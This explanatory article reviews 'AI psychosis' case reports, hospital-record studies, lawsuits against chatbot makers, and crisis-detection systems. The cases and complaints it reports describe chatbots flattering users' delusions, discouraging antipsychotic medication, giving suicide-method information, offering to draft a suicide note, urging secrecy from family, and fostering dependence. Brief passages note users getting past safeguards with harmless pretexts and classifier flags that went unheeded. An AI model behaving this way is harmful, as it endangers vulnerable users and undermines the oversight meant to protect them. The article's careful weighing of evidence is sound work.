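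*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) argues that AI psychosis is probably not a new disorder, because people with psychosis have always worked the media of their time into their delusions. It does note that chatbots differ from books and films in one important way, which is that they respond to the user.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, has a more practical complaint. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved at all, which drowns out the patients whom a chatbot may really have made ill. He and two colleagues propose asking which of four roles the chatbot played:

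- a catalyst, which triggers psychotic symptoms in someone who has never had them
- an amplifier, which worsens symptoms in someone with a history of psychosis or delusions
- a co-author, which helps develop a story over time and encourages the user to act on it
- an object, which the delusion is about, as when someone believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers

Torous expected a wave of patients after the press reports, but it never came, and he thinks chatbots are very rarely the catalyst. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told Wired in 2025 that he had counted a dozen cases serious enough for hospital care. The two accounts are compatible, since a dozen patients is few for a large city and the chatbot may not have been the catalyst for all of them.

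### A woman searching for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes perhaps the best-known case in which AI may have been a catalyst for psychosis. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had never been manic or psychotic before. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

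After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o for various tasks, including trying to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was supposed to find. She stayed up another night with the chatbot, giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy."

Some of the chatbot's replies were sensible, such as its warnings that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online and claimed that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that would let her talk to something that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

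Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking rapidly. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her earlier medication, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate." She recovered after three days in the hospital on the same antipsychotic.

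After reading her chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had helped the first delusion form, unlike the televisions and radios that feature in ordinary delusions. As evidence against a causal role, they also note that the second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, so she could evidently become delusional without it. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

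Her case is also hard to classify using Torous's categories. She had no history of psychosis, so she fits the catalyst role as he describes it. But some researchers reserve that role for people who were previously healthy, and she had three psychiatric diagnoses.

Pierre and colleagues suggest studying whether better knowledge of AI would help prevent such episodes. Ms. A had worked with language models and understood how they function, but this didn't protect her. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla objects that the proposal makes users responsible for a danger that comes from the technology.

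### A manic episode after psychedelic drugs

The chatbot's role is easiest to examine in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), because the patient gave his doctors a transcript. He was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He was also under stress from work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier.

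During that week he talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to make sense of his drug experience. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it because of its link to AI. His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department.

ChatGPT had given him some good advice. It told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Far more often, it praised his ideas. "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed," it wrote. It also suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations.

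When the patient asked what mania was, the chatbot replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It thus treated his question as evidence that he was well. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and said a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision.

The hospital detained him under mental health law, and he then agreed to take olanzapine. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT." Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital. He was still mildly manic at first and stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, but he recovered without it. He described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis."

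Shah and Morrin diagnosed a drug-induced manic episode. They consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They found no request for flattery in the transcript, though the man might have made one in another chat. After recovering, he put the same prompt into a different language model, and the reply included a suggestion to speak to a doctor. This shows that the praise was not inevitable, but because a model's replies vary, one comparison can't show that the second model was safer.

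### A treatment that seemed to fail

A chatbot can also make an existing illness harder to treat. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had previously seen a school counselor for social anxiety. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Clinicians diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed daily tablets of paliperidone, an antipsychotic.

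Six weeks later he had improved only a little. His parents noticed he had become more secretive and spent most evenings alone online. A peer-support worker who had gained his trust learned that he was talking for several hours a day to a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me." When he worried about his medication, the chatbot supported his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

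This changed what his doctors thought was wrong. A patient who doesn't improve while taking an antipsychotic may need a different drug, but this patient needed a reliable way to take the one he had. He and his parents agreed to switch to injections, with the first two doses a week apart and the rest monthly.

The team told him they were concerned that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but didn't argue with him about whether Noah was right. In four weekly sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with users and are not conscious clinicians. He and the team wrote a safety plan under which he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for short, supervised tasks. An in-person group for people with social anxiety became his main source of support.

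Over about three months he held his delusions less firmly, saw more people and grew disappointed with the chatbot for misleading him. He was more stable when he received his injections consistently, so the medication may explain much of the recovery. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that he may also have missed doses for other reasons, such as not believing he was ill. Their report contains no transcript, so readers can't check how far the chatbot went beyond agreeing with him.

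### What the timing can and cannot establish

In all three cases, symptoms worsened around the same time as heavy chatbot use. This timing can rule out some explanations. For instance, the 19-year-old already had psychosis when his chatbot use escalated, so the escalation can't have started the psychosis.

Showing that a chatbot did cause an illness is much harder. When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they may stop the drug, see whether the symptom clears, and note whether it returns if the patient takes the drug again. Ms. A's history resembles this test, because her delusions cleared in the hospital and came back after she returned to ChatGPT. But by then she had also restarted the stimulant, stopped the antipsychotic and lost sleep, and any of these might explain the relapse.

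Some overlap between heavy chatbot use and psychosis would occur by chance. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, and that 10 million people use chatbots heavily. About 2,000 of those users would develop psychosis in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some would have chat logs full of delusions, and doctors might publish a few of their cases.

Doctors are also more likely to write up a striking case than an uneventful one. If a chatbot persuades a manic user to see a doctor, the doctor may never hear about the chatbot's role, and would have little reason to publish the case even if they did. Case reports can therefore show that a chatbot has agreed with a patient's delusions, but not how often chatbots do so or how often they help.

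The reports are more convincing about particular decisions than about whole illnesses. The man who refused olanzapine named a chatbot's advice as an influence, and his transcript contains such advice, though he might still have refused without it because he didn't believe he was manic. It is harder to trace a psychotic illness to weeks of praise from a chatbot, because drugs, lost sleep and stress were also involved.

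### Searching hospital records

In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for such patients across a whole regional health service. They searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients, which contained more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they searched for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings they had asked ChatGPT to suggest.

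The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. In 11 cases it appeared to worsen delusions. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders in which patients used chatbots to fixate on calories. Mania worsened in a few patients, and others used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

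Helpful uses were at least as common in the notes as harmful ones. The researchers found 32 patients who had used chatbots to understand their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and another 20 who had used them to organize practical tasks.

The 38 patients make up about 0.07% of the 54,000 whose records the team searched. This is not an incidence rate, which measures new cases among people at risk over a set period. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot and were therefore at risk. The case count is also incomplete, because clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots and could record only what came up. If 100 patients had been harmed and one in ten mentioned it, the search would have found ten. If clinicians then asked more often and two in ten mentioned it, the search would find 20, even though the number of patients harmed hadn't changed.

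In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise in such notes over the study period to greater awareness among staff. He believes the 38 patients are the "tip of the iceberg." There are plausibly more cases that no one recorded, but some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

A larger American study concentrated on psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way:

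| What the notes described | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Another possibility is that clinicians take a fuller history when they first meet a patient, and so are more likely to hear about chatbot use.

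The researchers also sorted the 28 harmful cases by Torous's four roles. They classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18, an object in six and a catalyst in three. None fit the co-author role, and one fit no category. This supports Torous's view that the catalyst role is uncommon, although clinicians' notes may lack the details needed to distinguish the roles.

Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the model's reputation for sycophancy, but more than half of the study period fell after the release, and chatbot use was growing anyway.

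Bergson and colleagues write that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak. The hospital figure is the share of mental health patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked a chatbot to worse psychosis. OpenAI's figure is the share of all users who show possible signs in a single week, whether or not the chatbot affected them.

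Researchers at South London and Maudsley, a group of British psychiatric hospitals and clinics, plan a similar search. They will also read the notes of some patients with psychosis for signs that chatbots affected their symptoms.

### Asking patients about chatbots

Records contain only what clinicians learn, and patients often don't tell them about using AI for mental health support. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, cite a survey of 1,200 American psychologists, 77% of whom had treated patients who used AI this way. In the survey of young Americans, 63% of those who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told no one. *The Parallel Consultation* also reports from that survey that those who sought such advice had nearly twice the odds of having recently discussed their mental health with a physician as those who didn't. Many of them may therefore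 have had a chance to tell a physician about their chatbot use.

Shah and Morrin recommend asking patients which models they use, how often, for what purpose and how this affects their work and relationships. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas would ask about chatbot use especially when early treatment for psychosis seems to fail in someone who spends a lot of time online. Patients who expect disapproval may not mention their chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues describe an approach that treats it as normal, asks about its benefits before its problems and invites patients to bring in their conversations.

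*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) groups such questions under five headings. The table's last column applies them to the 19-year-old, whose doctors did not use the framework.

| Item | What the clinician explores | What it might have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which programs the patient uses, how much, and what private information they share | Several hours a day with one chatbot |
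| Why | What needs AI meets that other people or resources don't | A wish to be understood |
| Attachment | How the patient describes the relationship, and what it is like to be without the chatbot | He saw it as the only one who understood him |
| Reality and risk | Whether AI has influenced beliefs, treatment decisions or behavior in a crisis | It had encouraged him to skip doses |
| Effect on functioning | Changes in sleep, work, study, relationships and treatment | Evenings alone and a treatment that seemed not to work |

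The order of the items can vary, and not every patient needs all of them. A patient who uses ChatGPT to summarize lecture notes may need only the first two. The framework doesn't measure the risk of suicide or violence. If a patient says they have discussed suicide with a chatbot, the clinician still has to do a standard risk assessment.

Hudon and colleagues based AWARE on their reading of the literature and offer it mainly for teaching, not as a screening test. They state that nobody has validated it. Researchers don't yet know whether its five headings cover what matters, whether clinicians who use it learn more, or whether their patients do better.

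### Limiting use during acute illness

Clinicians can try to interrupt a harmful pattern once they know about it, and the "no ChatGPT" plan was the strictest attempt. Shah and Morrin compare it to reducing noise and other stimulation around someone who is manic. They recognize that it limited the patient's right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but considered this justified because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use at the time and the restriction was temporary and regularly reviewed. The plan continued with his consent after he left the hospital.

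The 19-year-old's plan left him some access and depended on his cooperation. Deleting the chat history and turning off memory could also help, since a new conversation contains no record of agreement for the model to continue.

Neither case can show that restricting chatbot use worked. The man in the first case also stopped taking drugs, slept, and received medication and therapy. The younger man also started injections and joined a support group. Kahlon and colleagues say that restricting chatbot use is based on expert opinion and that research has not yet shown it to improve psychiatric outcomes. There is much better evidence that long-acting injections prevent relapse in psychosis generally, but Palaniyappan and Krishnadas found none specific to patients who skip doses because of a chatbot.

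A trial could give some patients on standard treatment a plan to limit chatbot use, then compare their symptoms, missed doses and readmissions with those of patients on standard treatment alone. It would also need to check whether patients were hiding their chatbot use. A ban might reduce exposure to bad advice, but it could also lead patients who trust the chatbot more than their doctor to stop telling the doctor about their chatbot use.

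## Lawsuits as evidence of harm

A psychiatrist can ask to read a patient's chat log but has no way to find out how the company's safety systems scored it. A plaintiff may be able to find out through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Lawyers can then demand complete chat histories, internal test results and staff messages, and question employees under oath.

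Most of what the public has seen so far is weaker than that because it comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers choose the exchanges that best support their claims. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine describe their own experiences from personal knowledge. They allege everything else "upon information and belief," which means they think it is true but have not yet proved it. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, asked the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. That is a fair point, though a company's reply is just as selective.

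### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14. She alleged that he had formed a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and that he withdrew from the rest of his life as the attachment deepened. According to her complaint, the character urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died.

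The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes how she answered two questions that also matter in later cases.

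One question was whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's replies. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive them. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The other question was whether the chatbot was a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. According to Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the harms and gave Character.AI significant help. In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants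 appeal early.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, and the case was dismissed in October 2026 without a finding on the facts. A settlement is poor evidence of whether a product caused harm, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial even if it expects to win, and a family may accept to avoid years of litigation. No jury heard Sewell's full chat history or any expert testimony about what else was happening in his life.

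### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." It said it hoped to sell itself by the end of November or early December and would shut the platform down if nobody made a workable offer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property.

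The company did not say how much of its trouble came from lawsuits. Even if lawsuits were the main cause, that would not show that the allegations are true, since a company has to pay its lawyers whether or not it is at fault. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, which makes it less likely that internal documents will come out at a trial.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts within months. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

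#### What the family alleges

The first of the complaint's two main allegations about the replies is that ChatGPT handled a crisis dangerously. It allegedly continued the conversation when it should have ended it, gave Adam information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note.

The second allegation is that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see." Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. According to the complaint, the chatbot urged him not to and offered their conversation as the place where someone would see him. If the complaint quotes this reply accurately and in full, the allegation is among the most serious in the case, because the chatbot discouraged a step that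 might have brought help.

The family also argues that OpenAI had the information it needed to intervene. Its moderation software allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Only 23 had a confidence score above 90%, so the clarity of the warning depends partly on what threshold the company should have used. The steady rise is stronger evidence of a warning than any single score. The last image Adam uploaded, shortly before his death, reportedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. That supports the claim that the safeguards failed, but it weakens the claim that the software detected the danger at the end.

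According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. This total doesn't separate encouragement from warnings or helpline referrals, which also mention suicide.

#### The change in OpenAI's rules

Some of the family's evidence comes from documents OpenAI published, so outsiders can check it. TIME quotes guidelines from July 2022 that told the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. In May 2024, just before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with guidance that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" but also must not encourage self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025 and told the model to take extra care instead.

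The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI loosened the rules to keep people talking. They point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing is consistent with their claim, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might also have written more under the old rules. Refusal isn't obviously safer, either. K-Bench, the benchmark with simulated patients, gives credit for asking what triggers suicidal thoughts and whether the person is safe, which a chatbot can't do if it ends the conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide. Internal messages from 2024 might show whether the new rule was a reasonable clinical idea that the model carried out badly or a commercial decision presented as a clinical one.

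The complaint also cites OpenAI's test results, which don't depend on anyone's selection of Adam's messages. GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-message test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on a later test that used longer dialogues. The second test may have been harder in other ways too, but on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." DelusionEval later found the same pattern in a newer model.

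#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Its central claim was that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he had also told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, and OpenAI said that by his account they had ignored him.

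OpenAI argued that Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress were at least partly to blame. It also said he had tried to get around the safeguards. In *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was finding fault with everyone else, including Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

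The two accounts are partly compatible. A chatbot can refer someone to a helpline 100 times and still give a dangerous reply on another occasion, as chatbots did in the logs Moore and colleagues studied. Adam could have been at risk for years, and ChatGPT could still have made him worse. But the two sides do disagree about the safeguards. If a teenager could get past them by giving a harmless reason for his questions, OpenAI can call that misuse, while the family can call it a defect the company should have expected.

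Only the full transcripts could show how often and in what order each kind of reply occurred. OpenAI submitted them to the court under seal, saying the original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats. An update to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, so more of the record may become public.

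### The coordinated California cases

Raine is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge can handle the questions they share. The judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service, in which case strict product liability would not apply.

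The growth from 12 suits to 33 doesn't mean harm nearly tripled. Lawyers had told the court early in the year they planned to file more cases, and publicity brings in families who might not have thought of suing.

Seven of the suits were filed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they concerned six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide, and that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

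A suit filed the following month concerns the death of someone other than the user. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a related suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned which courts could hear the claims and did not decide whether they were true.

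### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main accusation is that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The examples include dangerous medical advice and replies that encouraged suicide, violence or delusions. The states also accuse the company of using sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some claims are unrelated to mental health and concern AI agents that hacked other companies.

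To win a claim of deception, a state generally has to show that a company misled consumers. Unlike the families, it doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so it could win without settling the medical question of causation.

The states also coordinated the eight suits and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages across the suits, so they are not independent investigations.

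OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. It called for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

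The company's average could be accurate and still hide a few very heavy users. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers average 15 minutes a day, but the ten most at risk spend 3.7 hours, as Adam allegedly did. The other 990 would average about 13 minutes.

The allegations may also be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that they could all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any safer.

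### A suit over Gemini

Garcia sued Google for supporting Character.AI. A North Carolina couple is suing the company over its own assistant, Gemini, alleging that it negligently released a dangerous version on school-issued Chromebooks. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, they say their previously healthy 13-year-old daughter developed a "life-threatening obsession" and that Gemini coached her in planning suicide. The school setting could matter legally because a company that supplies software for classrooms can hardly claim it didn't expect children to use it.

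### What the allegations have in common

The suits involve several products and very different users. The third column of the table lists allegations, not findings.

| Case or plaintiff | User | What the chatbot allegedly did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Boy, 14 | Acted as a romantic partner | Suicide |
| Raine | Boy, 16 | Became his closest confidant and discouraged him from alerting his family | Suicide |
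| Habib | Boy, 15 | Convinced him through talk about philosophy that life was suffering | Suicide |
| Adams | Man, 56 | Confirmed delusions about his mother | Killing of his mother, then suicide |
| Hill | Woman who longed to contact a dead loved one | Manipulated her over several months | Psychosis, now recovering |
| Man in California | Has bipolar disorder | Deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt | Self-harm |
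| North Carolina couple | Girl, 13 | Coached her in planning suicide | Obsession that endangered her life |

Plaintiffs repeatedly allege that users came to depend on the chatbot, that it validated whatever they believed or felt, that it encouraged secrecy, and that safeguards failed when they were most needed. The secrecy allegation appears in the state suits as well as in Raine. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities.

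Some of this similarity comes from the lawyers. Tech Justice Law worked on Garcia's case and has filed more than a dozen suits against OpenAI, and a law firm is likely to reuse a description that was persuasive in an earlier case. The better reason to take the pattern seriously is that researchers, using their own definitions, have found validation, claims of attachment and failed crisis responses in chat logs and tests. Some plaintiffs may also have donated their logs to research, so this evidence may not be wholly independent of the lawsuits.

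The differences between the cases matter more for causation. Adam Raine and ChatGPT allegedly came to exchange more than 650 messages a day. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a boy in Lebanon, as healthy and without a history of mental health problems, and says that "a few conversations" over three months changed his outlook. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This count is weak evidence of manipulation, because any discussion of Greek philosophy might contain those words. His lawyers say that ChatGPT began the philosophical talk unprompted, but according to the San Francisco Focal's account of the complaint, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius.

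Mathias allegedly began to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the app. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT continued to give teenagers dangerous replies after it stopped using the model that most of the other suits blame.

### What a court would need to decide

A family that sues over a defective design has to identify the defect. This is harder with an LLM than with a car, because no engineer wrote the harmful reply. National Law Review suggests that developers may use this as a defense, since they can't trace a particular output to a specific piece of programming. Plaintiffs therefore focus on developers' design decisions, such as turning memory on by default, rewarding agreeable replies and not ending dangerous conversations.

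They must then show that the defect caused the harm. In California, a jury must find it more likely than not that the defect was a substantial factor. It need not be the only cause, so proof that Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT would not end his parents' case. But they would have to persuade the jury that a safer version of ChatGPT, perhaps one that alerted them, would probably have made a difference.

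Experts could use DelusionEval's method to replay Adam's conversations with a chatbot of such a design. This would show what that chatbot would have written, but not what Adam would have done next.

Statistics could help with the more general question of whether chatbots can cause suicide at all. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some courts also use them to judge whether an exposure caused a particular person's harm. Their rule of thumb is that the exposure must more than double the rate of harm to be "more likely than not" the cause. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers would die by suicide in a year without heavy chatbot use, and 15 with it. Chatbots would then account for five of those 15 deaths, so the chance that they caused any one of them, judging by the rates alone, would be a third, which is too low to pass the test. Researchers don't yet have such rates for chatbots, so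 much will depend on individual evidence, especially the chat logs.

Earlier illness makes it even harder to show that a chatbot caused harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes the suit of a man with bipolar disorder, who says that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. He needs to separate the harm it added from the course his illness would have taken anyway, though he doesn't need to prove that it made him ill. Even psychiatrists could not do this with confidence for their own patients.

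Lawyers in AI cases may argue about rival causes of harm much as they have in social media cases. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held social media companies liable for harm to minors. Before a later round of trials, the two sides fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence might reveal another cause of a teenager's distress, but it might also lead jurors to blame the family for harm that a product made worse.

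When a user hurts someone else, a court also has to decide what the company owed a person who never used the chatbot. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defense may be harder to make in the Adams case. Lawyers for Adams's estate, Edelson PC (2026), allege that ChatGPT validated her son's belief that she was a threat to him over months of conversations, so OpenAI may have had a record of who was in danger.

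## Detecting risk and limiting harmful use

Software can flag a message as dangerous without anyone acting on it. The Raine family alleges that this happened with many of Adam's messages. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. AI companies have since used detection systems to trigger helpline notices, human review and alerts to relatives. They also try to prevent problems by training models to disagree with users, suggesting breaks and restricting what teenagers can do.

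### From a flag to a response

Suppose a user writes, "Everyone would be better off without me." A classifier gives the message a risk score, such as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, often taking some of the earlier conversation into account. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the company, the software takes an extra step, such as replying more carefully or texting the user's sister.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries" for ChatGPT. A model trained for the purpose writes short notes about warning signs in what a user said earlier. If someone says on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday asks a question that seems harmless by itself, the note gives ChatGPT a reason to be careful. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others, so they don't address dependence or most delusions. In more than 4,000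 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal when they never were.

A company can also change which model responds. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. In the trial of a generative version of Woebot, flagged messages never reached the LLM.

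Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a detection system, separate from Claude, that displays a banner without ending the conversation. The banner lists local helplines and links to Koko, a nonprofit that helps people write a safety plan in about five minutes. The plan covers their warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the conversation. The banner won't reappear for about two hours, so a user who gets worse in that time depends on Claude's own replies.

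The classifier that triggers the banner also flags fiction about suicide, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. This may catch someone who describes their own plans as a character's, but it will also interrupt novelists. Anthropic has a separate procedure for judging how specific and imminent the danger is when a concern reaches it another way, such as through a user report.

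The therapy chatbot Ash also combines a banner triggered by a classifier with referrals from the conversational model. In the company's audit, the model caught nearly all the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, which supports using both.

OpenAI goes further and sometimes alerts another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, which works like this:

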